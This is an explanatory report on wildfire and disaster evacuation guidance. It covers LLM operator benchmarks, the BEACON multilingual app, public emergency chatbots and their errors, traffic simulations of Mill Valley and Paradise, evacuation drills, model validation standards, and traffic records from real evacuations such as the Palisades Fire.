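Individual messages led to far fewer failures than broadcasts in every pairing. They also doubled the share of civilians saved when Gemma was the operator and the threats were fixed. When Qwen was the operator, the share saved hardly changed, and almost all the avoided failures became timeouts.

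Gonella and colleagues treat a timeout as an acceptable fallback because the civilian is unharmed when the run ends. That is lenient for a fire, where someone still on the streets may be in its path. Some civilians timed out because the operator kept sending them back and forth between two points. When the threats could move, they caught many of the civilians being sent back and forth. Among civilians who failed under Qwen's short individual messages, the share of instructions that sent them back to where they had been two turns earlier rose from 1.7% with fixed threats to 23.3% with moving ones.

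The low save rates look worse because a safe path always existed at the start. The researchers ran an ordinary path search on every starting position and discarded any from which a civilian could not reach an exit without meeting a threat. When the threats stayed still, a program that read out the path from that search could have saved every civilian who followed it, while Gemma, the better of the two small models, saved about half.

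Giving the operator the list of connected points that a path search uses often made the results worse. When Gemma had the list as well as the image, its save rate with short individual messages fell by 27.7 percentage points, and nearly all of those civilians timed out. Qwen saved more people with the list only when its individual messages were detailed. Both models generally did worse without the image.

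OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a stronger model, did much better when the researchers tested it on one easy and one hard map with fixed threats. On the hard map, short individual messages saved 57.7% of civilians, while 2.3% failed and 40.0% timed out. Detailed individual messages saved 65.6%, compared with 54.6% for the best broadcast. GPT-5.4 almost never led anyone into a threat, but about a third of civilians still failed to reach an exit that a path search could have found. The two maps cost about $400 to run. The researchers did not pay the estimated $10,800 for the full set, so they did not test GPT-5.4 with moving threats.

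Comparing individual with broadcast messages also measures the value of location data. An operator writing to one civilian knew that person's location and could name the next point to move to, while the broadcasting operator did not receive the civilians' positions. A real service would need everyone's location and a working phone network to send a new message at every turn.

The biggest gap between the benchmark and a real evacuation is that models played the civilians. The results held up when a different model played them, but this doesn't show that either model behaves like a frightened person. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026), simulated evacuees with conscientious or agreeable personalities tended to follow instructions, while neurotic ones were more likely to panic. The prompts specified these personalities, and the behaviour had not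 yet been checked against real evacuations. Compliance in these simulations therefore depends partly on how the researcher describes the civilians.

The civilians in *Guide Me Out* also couldn't reply to ask a question or report a blocked street, so the benchmark did not test conversation, the main thing a language model adds to a route planner. Each map had only three civilians, so there were no queues. Gonella and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliable enough to guide people alone, and suggest using them to draft messages for a human operator to check.

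### A multilingual guide with separate routing software

About 26 million people in the United States have limited English, yet more than 80% of wireless emergency alerts and state or county evacuation orders go out only in English. Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* as their reason for building BEACON, a phone app that combines a chatbot with a route map and a packing checklist.

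BEACON takes the user's position from the phone and weather data from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It gets fire perimeters, evacuation orders and some shelter locations from Watch Duty, a non-profit whose reporters follow emergency radio. A major fire in Los Angeles County can require the reporters to monitor more than 20 frequencies at once, according to Watch Duty, which is building a tool that uses Google's Gemini to transcribe the radio traffic. Faster updates would help BEACON, but its users could receive wrong street names if the tool makes transcription errors.

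When a fire or evacuation zone is close enough, BEACON calculates a danger score from the weather:

$$\text{HWP} = 0.213\,G^{1.50}\,V^{0.73}\,(1-M)^{5.10}\,S$$

HWP stands for Hourly Wildfire Potential. $G$ is the speed of wind gusts in metres per second, $V$ measures how dry the air is, $M$ is soil moisture on a scale from 0 to 1, and $S$ lowers the score when snow is on the ground. Doubling the gust speed nearly triples the score, while raising soil moisture from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts it by almost three-quarters. The software averages the score over a square about 27 km wide, so two roads a few kilometres apart get nearly the same value. The score is therefore useful for warning people about a dangerous area, but it rarely helps them choose between roads out of the same town.

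Because the calculation takes time, BEACON runs it at intervals that depend on how dangerous it rates the location. A small classifier rates the location as safe, elevated, high or extreme, using recent scores, their trend and their 24-hour average. Because it relies on past scores, the classifier may react late to a sudden change of wind, when people most need a new assessment. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how long the intervals are or how often the ratings are right.

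BEACON uses separate software, OpenRouteService, to look for the shortest route to a shelter without entering fire perimeters, evacuation zones, high-danger areas or reported hazards. Taken literally, this rule would leave no route for anyone who starts inside an evacuation zone, and the published description doesn't explain how the app handles that case. The method also ignores traffic, so it could send a whole neighbourhood down the same road to the same shelter, a problem CrisisChat was designed to avoid.

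The language model receives a note saying either that a safe route is on the user's map or that none exists and it should tell the user to call 911. The model therefore doesn't choose the route, though a prompt can't guarantee that it will never make up directions. For languages that OpenRouteService does not support, another language model translates the turn-by-turn instructions.

The BEACON team ran a limited test of the app using data on nine Colorado fires from July to September 2025. They described how it behaved but did not report how many conversations, routes or languages they tried. In an example near Montrose County, BEACON's routes avoided every active fire perimeter, while commercial services returned routes through areas that the team had asked them to avoid. This mostly verifies that the software works as designed, because OpenRouteService treats those areas as hard limits.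 Validation would require checking whether the recommended roads were open and whether people who speak little English understood the directions.

The team also checked what happens when parts of the system fail. If the database of past conversations is unreachable, for example, the chatbot continues without it. If no safe route exists, the app shows the user the message to call 911. The team reports that the app gave some useful response in every such session, but does not report testing it on a phone with no signal.

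### Chatbots in actual emergencies

California's fire agency, Cal Fire, has a public chatbot. *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (Governor of California, 2025) advertised "near-real-time emergency information". Reporters who tried it a few weeks later found that it could not provide information about evacuation orders (The Markup, *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*, 2025). It said one fire was 50% contained, a figure six days out of date, when the fire was 85% contained. It listed what to pack when they asked about an "evacuation kit", but not when they asked about a "go bag". Before launch, a team of about four people had tested it with questions they expected from the public. Cal Fire said it was improving the answers.

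People also turned to chatbots during the Pacific tsunami alert of July 2025. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, repeatedly posted replies on X saying officials had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m. The warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m. Four minutes after posting that claim, Grok gave another user the correct information that evacuations were under way. Anyone who believed the false claim would have had no reason to look for an evacuation route, but the waves did no major damage, and the report doesn't identify anyone who stayed in danger because of Grok's error.

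There seems to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of someone following a chatbot's directions out of a disaster. The closest cases involve hikers. *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (Williams, 2026) reports that rescuers brought three novice hikers off Mount Shasta in California after the hikers planned their trip with Gemini. *ChatGPT's hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes two hikers who needed a helicopter after ChatGPT directed them onto a mountain traverse that neither had the skills to cross. These hikers had time to check the advice, which someone fleeing a fire may not have. News reports of rescues can't show how often chatbots give bad directions, because trips that go well rarely make the news.

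## How are evacuation plans tested in simulators and drills?

Officials can't empty a town to test its evacuation routes, so they use computer simulations and drills in which volunteers drive part of a route. A simulation can model every household driving at once, but its results depend on guesses about when people leave and how many cars they take. A drill has real drivers, but usually too few to fill a road.

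### Building a simulated evacuation

SUMO, the microscopic simulator that Hasan and Van Hentenryck used to check their flood plans, is free, and so is the road map it needs. Chen, Shafi and Chen (2020), in *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas*, used both to simulate evacuations of two Californian towns, Paradise and Mill Valley. Their work at Google Research followed five steps:

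1. Download the road map from OpenStreetMap and correct it. Typical errors are a wrong number of lanes, a misplaced stop sign, or a ramp that does not join the motorway. Test traffic exposes most of them, because cars pile up at a faulty connection.
2. Multiply the number of households by the number of cars each will take, and spread the cars along the residential streets.
3. Draw a departure time for each car from a bell-shaped curve, which gives the usual S-shape when the departures are added up over time.
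4. Every second, work out how fast each car can go, given the car ahead.
5. Every few minutes, update the average travel time on each road and let drivers switch to the quickest way out.

Simulating ten hours of traffic takes between 15 minutes and an hour, so planners can try dozens of variations on a plan.

The rule in step 4 comes from Stefan Krauss. A driver's speed $v$ is safe if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le g + \frac{v_\ell^2}{2b}$$

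where $\tau$ is the reaction time, $b$ is how hard cars brake, $g$ is the gap to the car ahead and $v_\ell$ is that car's speed. The left side is the distance the driver needs to stop. The right side is the distance available if the car ahead brakes to a halt. Each car goes as fast as this rule allows, up to roughly the speed limit.

If both cars travel at 10 metres a second (36 km an hour) and the reaction time is one second, the braking terms cancel, so the gap must be at least 10 metres. Adding 7.5 metres for the car and the space it keeps when stationary gives one car every 17.5 metres, or about 2,060 cars an hour in one lane. Town roads carry far fewer because cars stop at lights and wait to merge. In both towns, Chen and colleagues found that the worst bottlenecks were junctions.

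The rule also keeps cars from hitting each other, so a simulated evacuation has no crashes unless the user blocks a road to represent one. SUMO also breaks up deadlocks by removing any car that has waited at the front of a junction for more than five minutes and putting it back further along its route when there is room. Chen and colleagues warn that this makes very dense jams less realistic, so the simulator is least reliable in gridlock, which is what an evacuation plan most needs to prevent.

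Google later simulated Mill Valley a second time, as Pierce and Anderson (2023), in *Improving traffic evacuations*, describe. The table lists the main inputs.

| Input | Value in the second study | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Roads and lanes | OpenStreetMap | Anyone can check it against the street |
| Homes | About 11,400 | Census data |
| Cars per household | 1, 1.5 or 2 | A guess, since nobody knows how many cars people would take |
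| Departure times | Most cars leave within an hour | A guess, made after discussion with city officials |
| Other traffic | None at the start | An assumption that roughly fits the middle of the night |
| Driving style | Several levels of aggressiveness | An assumption that had little effect on the results |

Clearance time depends much more on the number of cars than on when they leave. Once the roads out are full, the queue clears at the same rate whether people leave within 30 minutes or 60. In the Paradise simulation, departure times were already close together, and halving their spread left the pace of the evacuation almost unchanged. Doubling the number of cars would roughly double the clearance time. Departure times do affect how long people sit in traffic, and where.

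Both Google studies simulate each car driving straight out of town. They leave out trips to fetch children, which Intini and colleagues say models should include when people have little notice to evacuate.

### Mill Valley

Mill Valley lies among steep, wooded hills in Marin County, north of San Francisco. Many hillside neighbourhoods have only one way out, down to the town centre, and the safest route from there leads to Highway 101. The city had an evacuation plan but no estimate of how long an evacuation would take.

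The first study simulated about 12,200 cars. When every driver took the shortest route under normal traffic rules, the average trip out of town took 74 minutes. Letting drivers switch to faster routes cut this only to 63 minutes, because the town has few alternative roads. Changing the lanes as well cut it to 16 minutes. Chen and colleagues proposed reversing the inbound side of East Blithedale Avenue, the main road to the highway, removing its traffic lights and splitting the cars into three streams with no lane changes between them.

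Pierce and Anderson write that the first study's recommendations, such as changing the number of outgoing lanes on a main road, were not feasible. The 16-minute figure therefore applied to a road layout that the city could not create. The first study also assumed 6,000 households, while the second counted about 11,400 west of the highway.

For the second study, the researchers worked with city officials in order to recommend only changes the city could make. All the cars have to reach the highway through four lanes, two to the northern on-ramps and one each to the middle and southern ones. There is no room to build more, so the researchers looked for ways to keep all four busy. Under the city's preliminary plan, which already included some contraflow, the lane to the middle on-ramps was nearly empty.

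The final plan extends the contraflow section by about 300 metres, to a main intersection. This frees one of the usual outgoing lanes for cars heading to the middle on-ramps and gives the northern on-ramps two clear lanes for more than a kilometre. With 1.5 cars per household, simulated clearance time fell from 5.3 hours to 3.5.

These times can be checked against the flow through the lanes. At 1.5 cars per household, 17,100 cars have to get out. Dividing that number by the clearance time gives the average flow through all four lanes, and subtracting the published rate for the middle lane gives the flow through the other three.

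| Average cars per minute | Preliminary plan | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| All four lanes | 54 | 81 |
| Lane to the middle on-ramps | 4 | 18 |
| Each of the other three lanes | 17 | 21 |

The middle lane accounts for about half of the improvement. The published rates for the other lanes are harder to reconcile. Pierce and Anderson report that the flow to the northern on-ramps rose by more than 60%. If the flow to the southern ones stayed the same, that single lane must have carried at least 27 cars a minute, or about 1,600 an hour, which is more than Interstate 26 carried per lane ahead of Hurricane Floyd. The mismatch may arise because the rates are averages over different periods.

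Even 21 cars a minute per lane means about 1,270 an hour, sustained for three and a half hours. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 1,000 cars an hour for each exit lane in Lahaina. At that rate, Mill Valley would take at least 4.3 hours to clear, even with all four lanes full the whole time.

The number of cars per household matters at least as much as the plan. At the final plan's rate, evacuation would take 2.3 hours with one car per household and 4.7 hours with two. Zehra and Wong's figures for three California wildfires imply an average of about 1.5 or more, so the headline result is on the optimistic side. The city now tells residents, "Take one car, save the lives of those behind you." This appeal to helping others fits the incentives. In the first study, halving the number of cars saved about an hour when the roads were full, but Chen and colleagues calculate that a household that leaves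 one car behind saves itself only about half a second.

Mill Valley adopted the final plan. The 3.5-hour figure still comes only from simulation, and several of the assumptions behind it are favourable. The model assumes that Highway 101 starts out empty, but on a weekday afternoon its traffic could back up onto the ramps. The model also leaves out crashes, and a real contraflow lane carries no traffic until crews have put out the signs and barriers.

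The main inputs also don't include a fire. If nearly everyone has left home after an hour, about 12,000 cars are still on the road at that point, enough to fill 90 km of lane bumper to bumper. Many would be on the hillsides. In the Camp Fire, flames were reaching parts of Paradise about 80 minutes after the first report.

### How far the Paradise simulation matched 2018

Chen and colleagues could compare their simulation of Paradise with a real evacuation. They put 23,635 cars on the town's roads, nearly one for every resident, including children. With shortest routes and normal traffic rules, the average trip out took 106 minutes. Rerouting cut the average to 44 minutes, a much bigger gain than in Mill Valley, because Paradise has more roads out to spread the traffic across. Contraflow on three of the four exits in the model, with the fourth left open for rescue vehicles, cut the average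 to 15 minutes.

The rerouting result supports giving drivers live route advice in a town with several exits, but it depends on every driver having up-to-date traffic information. Chen and colleagues included the shortest-route case partly to represent a failure of the phone network.

The simulation also closed Pentz Road, on the side of town that the fire reached first. With contraflow in place, the average trip took 24 minutes if the road was closed from the start, but 28 if it closed at the peak of the evacuation, when more cars were already on it and had to turn back. The real fire closed every road out at some point, but the simulation closed only this one.

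The comparison with 2018 used newspaper reports of where people had died and where drivers had abandoned their cars. The simulated jams under normal traffic rules roughly matched the places where cars were abandoned, except on the northern part of Skyway, one of the main roads out. A witness also described junctions clogging quickly and traffic backing up along side streets, as in the simulation.

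This modestly supports the model's choice of bottlenecks. The deaths are weaker evidence than the cars, because the fire came from the east and deaths could have clustered there even if the roads had been clear. Chen and colleagues did not compare simulated evacuation times with real ones, and had no detailed record of when people left. They used news reports of the Camp Fire to help choose the departure curve, so the timing was not an independent prediction. A simulation could put the jams in the right places and still get the clearance time wrong by hours.

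### Three strategies in Marin County

California law requires local governments to assess their evacuation routes, but many small communities can't afford detailed studies. Soga, Comfort and colleagues tested three general strategies in four parts of Marin County: Ross Valley, Woodacre Bowl, Tamalpais Valley and a neighbourhood in Novato (*Testing Wildfire Evacuation Strategies and Coordination Plans*, 2024).

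The researchers linked a fire model to a traffic model to measure both trip times and how long cars were exposed to fire. They also included ordinary traffic, which the Mill Valley simulation left out. Their traffic model treats roads as queues and does not calculate each car's braking, so it is less detailed than SUMO.

Putting more people in each car had the most consistent benefit. It cut average travel time by 20% to 70% and average exposure to fire by 27% to 60%, depending on the place and the number of cars removed. Families can do this without help from the authorities, though sharing cars with neighbours takes more organising.

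Phased departure cut average travel time by 13.5% to 70% when the interval between zones' departures suited the place, but in some cases it exposed more vehicles to fire. The right interval depends on the speed of the fire and the number of evacuees, so a city that sets it in advance has to guess how fast the fire will move.

A ban on street parking cut average travel time by more than half in some cases but by only 9% in others. Soga and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the number of exits and the number of vehicles on the streets. For example, clearing parked cars does little if traffic is backing up from the only exit.

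The traffic model was checked against counts from roadside detectors during the morning and afternoon peaks. This tested it on ordinary commuting, so it doesn't show whether the model can predict what happens when thousands of people leave the same valley at once. The fire model works in one-hour steps, which may be adequate for a slow fire, but in a fast one a whole town may need to leave within a single step.

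### What drills have measured

Mill Valley held a drill at the end of September 2021 to test the idea of directing up to 2,500 cars into safe open areas so that the cars behind them could leave the hills sooner.

Reports of the turnout at the Mill Valley drill differ widely. KCBS Radio's *Mill Valley conducts simulated wildfire evacuation assisted by Google* reports around 170 volunteers, and KTVU's *Mill Valley teams up with Google researchers for large-scale evacuation drill* reports more than 500. The best figure is probably from the mayor, John McCauley, who thanked "over 250 community members" in a quote published by Cal Cities, an association of the state's cities, in *Mill Valley's partnership with Google* (2021). Some of the gap may come from one report counting only drivers and another counting everyone in the cars.

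McCauley told KTVU that the cars had cleared many of the main roads within ten minutes, but the rate depends on how many cars there were. With 170 cars, it was about 17 a minute, close to what the later simulation gave for one lane. With 500, it was 50 a minute. Without a count of cars in each lane, the drill can't confirm or refute the simulated rates.

The city has since considered using Bayfront Park and Tamalpais High School's sports fields as refuges, which together could hold about 4,000 closely parked cars, according to the local website Enjoy Mill Valley. At the final plan's rate, that many cars would take about 49 minutes to pass through the four lanes, provided they could enter the refuges quickly enough.

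On 26 April 2025, volunteers drove part of the adopted plan. Their route left East Blithedale Avenue and reached Hamilton Drive by a direction normally closed to traffic, according to Tamalpais Community Services District's *Mill Valley Evacuation Drill* (2025). KTVU's *Marin County conducts largest evacuation drill to prep for wildfires, earthquakes* reports that hundreds of people turned out and that cars lined up to imitate a traffic jam, but gives no times. In another drill, the Mill Valley Police Department planned to set up the contraflow lane. Neither drill measured how long the town would take to empty.

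The best recent measurements come from an evacuation drill held on 29 June 2024 in Roxborough Park, Colorado, a community of 1,057 homes. *Drilling for disaster preparedness*, by Dugstad, Bénichou and colleagues, describes the drill. Residents knew the date but not the time. At 9 a.m., the organisers told them a fire was approaching from the south and told them to leave by the northern routes. To imitate a real fire, the organisers had closed two of the four emergency exits. Observers noted when each tagged car left its part of the community and when it reached the fire station, where the drill ended.

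Observers recorded departure and arrival times for 77 cars. After just over 28 minutes, 90% of the cars had set off, and after just over 48 minutes, 90% had arrived. On average, preparing to leave took about half of the total time.

The 77 complete records leave out many of the slowest people. Observers recorded 125 cars setting out, and 90% of them had left by 58 minutes, which was later than the time by which 90% of the 77 had arrived. People who left late were less likely to appear at the fire station, perhaps because they gave up or avoided the traffic there. Dugstad and colleagues recommend treating 28 and 58 minutes as lower and upper bounds on the time by which 90% of people had left in the drill. A simulation that used only the 28-minute figure would have people leaving far too fast.

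An earlier drill in the same community, in 2019, produced similar curves. That time the organisers had announced the exact hour, and several people left before the drill began.

### What volunteers in calm conditions can't show

People who join drills differ from those who don't. About 12% of Roxborough Park's households signed up for its drill, and participants were 66 years old on average, while the community's median age is about 41. Few had children at home. They were probably better prepared than their neighbours. Most said they followed the recommended route.

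Drill participants left in daylight and good weather, when most residents were at home. After the 2018 Camp Fire and the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado, survivors reported much longer delays before leaving. Drill times are therefore better treated as the fast end of what to expect in a real evacuation.

A drill that only some households join can't reproduce the traffic jam of a full evacuation. The 128 households in the Roxborough Park drill registered 177 cars. If every home took cars at the same rate, about 1,460 would leave, and a single lane carrying 900 an hour would need 1.6 hours to clear them. Richmondside's *East Richmond holds mass fire evacuation drill* (2026) reports that one participant in Richmond, California, reached the assembly point in ten minutes, but that the drive would probably take much longer with thousands of people on the road.

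Drills are more useful for finding faults that occur before anyone reaches the road. In Roxborough Park, 9 of 98 people surveyed said they had received no alert, and some in the south couldn't understand the phone message, probably because of poor reception. Sonoma County's *After Action Report 2021 Camp Meeker Occidental Evacuation Exercise* found that about half of the alert calls reached an answering device, even though the county called only people who had registered for the drill. The first cars arrived 25 minutes after the alert. In Ashland, Oregon, many participants took longer than expected to get ready, about 30 minutes in some cases, according to Ashland.news' *Evaluating the wildfire evacuation drill*.

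These findings can improve simulations. The assumption in the Mill Valley simulation that most cars leave within an hour seems reasonable given the Roxborough figures, but only for people who respond as volunteers do.

### Formal tests of the models

In 2020, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20414, a protocol for verifying and validating models of evacuation from building fires. Before that, Ronchi, Kuligowski and colleagues complained in *The Process of Verification and Validation of Building Fire Evacuation Models* that testers used inconsistent procedures, or tests meant for other kinds of model. Some used guidelines for passenger ships.

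*Assessing the Verification and Validation of Building Fire Evacuation Models* proposes tests of single components, tests of behaviour that emerges when many people move together, and comparisons with experimental data. A component test has an answer that can be calculated by hand. In one test for ship evacuation models, a simulated person walks down a 40-metre corridor at one metre a second, and the model passes if the trip takes 40 seconds.

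Tests of emergent behaviour usually check only the direction of an effect. For example, a crowd should take longer to get through a corridor when more people are walking the other way. A model can pass this test and still get the size of the delay badly wrong.

Validation is harder to judge as a pass or fail, because no model matches an experiment exactly. Testers have to decide how large an error they will accept, ideally before they see the result, and ISO 20414 includes a procedure for choosing acceptance criteria. A two-minute error may be harmless in a plan for a stadium but fatal in one for a smoky stairwell. Evacuation models also draw some values at random, such as departure times, so testers have to compare many runs with the data, not just the best fit.

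Wildfire evacuation models need more tests because they combine several programs. Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues (2023), in *The verification of wildland–urban interface fire evacuation models*, set out tests for fire, people on foot, traffic and trigger buffers, and for how these parts work together. To test the link between fire and traffic, a tester could have the fire reach a road at minute 30 and check that no car enters the road afterwards. To test a trigger buffer, the tester could simulate a fire that spreads at a constant speed and check the buffer's edge against a distance calculated by hand. Ronchi and colleagues tried their protocol on WUI-NITY, an open wildfire evacuation platform, and on its trigger-buffer model, k-PERIL.

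Their protocol covers verification only. Validation needs records of how people behaved, and Gwynne, Ronchi and colleagues released the data from the 2019 Roxborough drill for this purpose. They found that the same data affected models differently, so a developer who adds good data still has to retest the model.

A developer could use the two Roxborough drills as an independent test by setting a model's departure curve from the 2019 data and then predicting the 2024 times. Even a good result would apply only to volunteers in one community.

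Researchers sometimes use "validation" to mean comparing one model with another. For example, *Equivalent Circuit Model based Electric Vehicle Evacuation with Mobile Charging Stations* checks its planned evacuation times against Aimsun, a commercial traffic simulator. The study attributes differences on longer routes to traffic signals and changes of speed, which its planning model simplifies. Such a comparison can reveal what a simple model leaves out, but both models could be wrong about how many people leave and when.

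Mill Valley could test part of its 3.5-hour estimate without evacuating the whole town. It would need the contraflow lane in place, enough volunteers to keep one of the four lanes full, and someone to count the cars. In the simulation, the middle lane carries 18 cars a minute, so 180 cars would keep it full for ten minutes.

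## What can records of real evacuations prove about a route recommendation?

Records of real evacuations reflect the fear, smoke and town-wide traffic that drills leave out. They can show when a road jammed, when fire closed it and roughly how many people used it, which is enough to identify a system that would have sent drivers into the flames. They can't show directly that other advice would have got people out sooner, because nobody on the road that day was following it.

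### Who is missing from the records

| Record | What it measures | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Phone location traces | Where a phone was at irregular moments | People without a phone, or whose apps don't share their location |
| Social-media location data | Number of users in an area, compared with a normal day | Non-users, and any movement within the area |
| Road detectors | Speed and number of vehicles at one point | Roads without detectors, and the start and purpose of each trip |
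| Connected-car data | Speed of cars that transmit their position | Older cars and people on foot |
| Surveys | Reasons for leaving, and routes from memory | People who died or didn't reply, and exact times |
| After-action reports | Orders, radio messages and responders' accounts | Whatever nobody logged |

A phone trace doesn't include the owner's address or reason for travelling, so analysts have to infer both. They usually take the place where the phone spends its nights as home, and count the owner as an evacuee if the phone leaves and stays away. *Estimating Wildfire Evacuation Decision and Departure Timing Using Large-Scale GPS Data* (2021) applied this kind of method to the 2019 Kincade Fire in Sonoma County. More than half of the evacuees it identified had left before any warning or order, or lived outside the zones that received one. About 46% of people inside the zones complied.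 This kind of inference could count someone on holiday that week as an evacuee, or miss someone who had switched off their phone.

The choice of data supplier also matters, because a simulator that matches one dataset might not match another. *Examining trip-level errors in passively collected mobile device data* compared five phone datasets for the same closure of Interstate 10 in Los Angeles. The number of devices stayed fairly steady at 2,000 on most days in two of the datasets, but rose and fell sharply in the other three.

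Facebook data are grouped into squares of about 2.4 by 2.4 km, so analysts can't follow individuals. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* compares the number of users in each square with the usual number there. For the Palisades and Eaton fires, it treats the share of users missing between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 8 January 2025 as the rate of compliance with evacuation orders, so residents who fled before any order count as complying.

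The study's formula may also make departures look more gradual than they were, because it counts everyone missing in a time slice as having left during that slice, then adds the slices up. If 100 users leave in the first of three slices and stay away, the formula, taken literally, counts 100 departures in every slice. The curve then shows 33% departed after the first slice, when all 100 have already left.

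The study also found that most evacuees went to residential areas, which matters for any recommender that assumes everyone is heading for a public shelter. But it splits the arrivals in each square among land uses in proportion to their area. If houses cover 80% of a square and a hotel covers 5%, the method assigns 80% of the arrivals to houses, even if everyone went to the hotel.

Detectors count every car, whether or not it is evacuating. Dugstad, Berthiaume and colleagues (2025) found in *Traffic flow data collection methods during wildfire evacuation* that automatic counters couldn't separate the volunteers from other traffic in the 2024 Roxborough Park drill. Drone footage captured the overall flow well but took a lot of work to prepare and process. Separating evacuees from other traffic is harder in a real evacuation because nobody tags the cars.

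### The Kincade Fire highway dataset

Public records of the routes people took are rare. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A highway vehicle routing dataset during the 2019 Kincade Fire evacuation*, published 21,160 trips on seven highways in Sonoma County. The trips run from 16 October to 13 November 2019, which covers the week before the fire and the week after it. The researchers built the dataset from phone locations in four steps:

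1. Remove duplicate points and points with an error of more than 50 metres.
2. Keep the points that lie within 50 metres of a highway's centre line.
3. Join each phone's points into trips, and drop any trip shorter than 762 metres, which is probably a car passing through an interchange.
4. Publish only the first and last point of each trip, with the time and the name of the highway.

The last step protects privacy by ensuring that nobody can use the dataset to work out where a person lives, but it also removes much of what a test of route advice needs. The dataset omits the home where each trip began and the streets between home and highway, and it doesn't mark which drivers were evacuating. Because phones report at irregular intervals, the first recorded point may also be some way past the ramp where the driver joined the highway.

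The sample is also small, averaging about 730 trips a day, or roughly four an hour on each highway, in a county that ordered more than 180,000 people to evacuate. Developers could use it to check whether a simulator puts about the right share of trips on each highway, but it is too sparse to estimate how many cars used one ramp in one hour.

Xu and colleagues checked the data by comparing speeds on the main evacuation weekend with speeds on the weekend before the fire. The average trip speed fell from 75 to 72 km/h, and the median from 74 to 68 km/h. A statistical test showed that the two sets of speeds were very unlikely to come from the same distribution. The drop in speed supports the dataset's general accuracy, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of fuller roads and more cautious driving.

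### How evacuation traffic differs from normal traffic

Road detectors can separate the two effects because they measure both speed and traffic density. California's freeways have more than 46,600 detectors, most of them loops of wire under the road surface. Where two loops lie a few metres apart, the time a car takes to get from one to the other gives its speed. Tests of similar loops in Minnesota found that their counts were at least 97% accurate.

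*Traffic dynamics during the 2019 Kincade wildfire evacuation* (Rohaert, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2023) used 69,116 traffic readings from 24 places. At the same traffic density, drivers went about 3.5 km an hour slower during the evacuation than on normal days. On a lane with 20 cars per kilometre, that means 70 fewer cars pass each hour. Road capacity fell by about 5%.

The 2020 Glass Fire, in the same part of California, had a smaller effect on traffic. Rohaert, Janfeshanaraghi and colleagues (2023), in *The analysis of traffic data of wildfire evacuation*, compared three days of the evacuation with the same weekdays in three earlier weeks. They used 25 of the 301 Sonoma County detector stations they started with, discarding some because the state database had wrongly labelled them as main lanes. At the same traffic density, vehicles travelled 1.1 to 1.2 km an hour slower during the evacuation,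 and road capacity fell by 1.9% to 3.1%, depending on the statistical method. The paper's discussion gives larger figures, up to 1.7 km an hour and 4.7%.

People who weren't evacuating probably diluted the Glass Fire measurements. The highway carried an average of 22,295 vehicles a day during the evacuation, within the range of the three normal weeks. The evacuation zones lay on only one side of the highway, whereas in the Kincade Fire they lay on both. Evacuees often take trailers and campers, but vehicle lengths hardly changed in the Glass Fire, though they changed noticeably in the Kincade Fire. This also suggests that few of the vehicles in the Glass Fire belonged to evacuees.

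Other evacuations have slowed traffic more. Janfeshanaraghi, Rohaert and colleagues found that speeds dropped by 7.5 km an hour in California's 2020 Silverado Fire. In *Evacuation traffic dynamics*, Dixit and Wolshon (2014) found that capacity was 10% to 16% lower during the evacuations for Hurricanes Ivan, Katrina and Gustav than in routine traffic.

These results mean that a simulator should adjust for how evacuation driving differs from everyday driving, but only modestly. If every lane out of Mill Valley carried 5% fewer cars, the simulated clearance time would rise from 3.5 hours to 3.7. With 16% fewer cars, it would rise to 4.2 hours. Doubling the number of cars per household would roughly double the clearance time, so better data on how many cars people take would improve the estimate more than better data on how they drive.

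All the measurements from the Kincade and Glass fires come from detectors on freeways. The streets and junctions where traffic in a hillside town usually jams have no such detectors, and smoke may slow drivers more there than on a wide road further from the fire.

### The Palisades evacuation of 7 January 2025

Pacific Palisades lies between the Santa Monica Mountains and the ocean, on the western edge of Los Angeles. Its main ways out are Sunset Boulevard, which runs through the middle, and the Pacific Coast Highway along the shore. The Highlands, a neighbourhood in the hills, has only two paved roads out, the four-lane Palisades Drive and a narrow emergency road that flames soon overran.

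Several independent records cover the day. The Los Angeles Fire Department's *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* draws on radio recordings and nearly 100 interviews. LAPD's *2025 Palisades Fire After-Action Report* (2025) is the police equivalent. *Homes were burning and roads jammed before evacuation order for Palisades Fire* (Boone, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) is an Associated Press reconstruction of the morning, based on scanner recordings and interviews with residents. University of Maryland researchers analysed traffic speeds using data from connected cars, and their work is summarised in INRIX's *Learning from the Palisades Fire* and the university's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups*.

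| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:29 a.m. | First emergency call | LAFD |
| 10:44 | Fire commander asks for help with traffic and evacuation | LAFD |
| 10:46 | Helicopter coordinator predicts a threat to buildings within 20 minutes | LAFD |
| About 11:00 | Eastbound traffic on Sunset begins to slow | INRIX |
| 11:12 | Phone alert tells residents to be ready to leave | Boone and colleagues |
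| 11:27 | Homes are burning | Boone and colleagues |
| 11:30 | Queue on Bienveneda Avenue, which feeds Sunset, is almost 1.6 km long | LAPD |
| 11:45 | Eastbound traffic on Sunset is down to 13 km an hour | INRIX |
| 12:07 p.m. | First evacuation order | Boone and colleagues |
| 1:05 | Police tell drivers at Palisades Drive to abandon their cars and walk | LAPD |
| 1:15 | Several abandoned cars are catching fire | LAPD |

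The road jammed before the order went out, because people who could see the fire had already left. Between noon and 1 p.m., 59% more vehicles than normal were leaving the area, and 43% of them tried to leave by Sunset, compared with 26% on an ordinary day. Together, these increases put about 159% more traffic than usual on Sunset.

Police officers at four junctions along Sunset couldn't keep traffic moving. The queues also delayed incoming police and fire crews. After the drivers fled on foot towards the Pacific Coast Highway, firefighters had to push their cars aside with a bulldozer.

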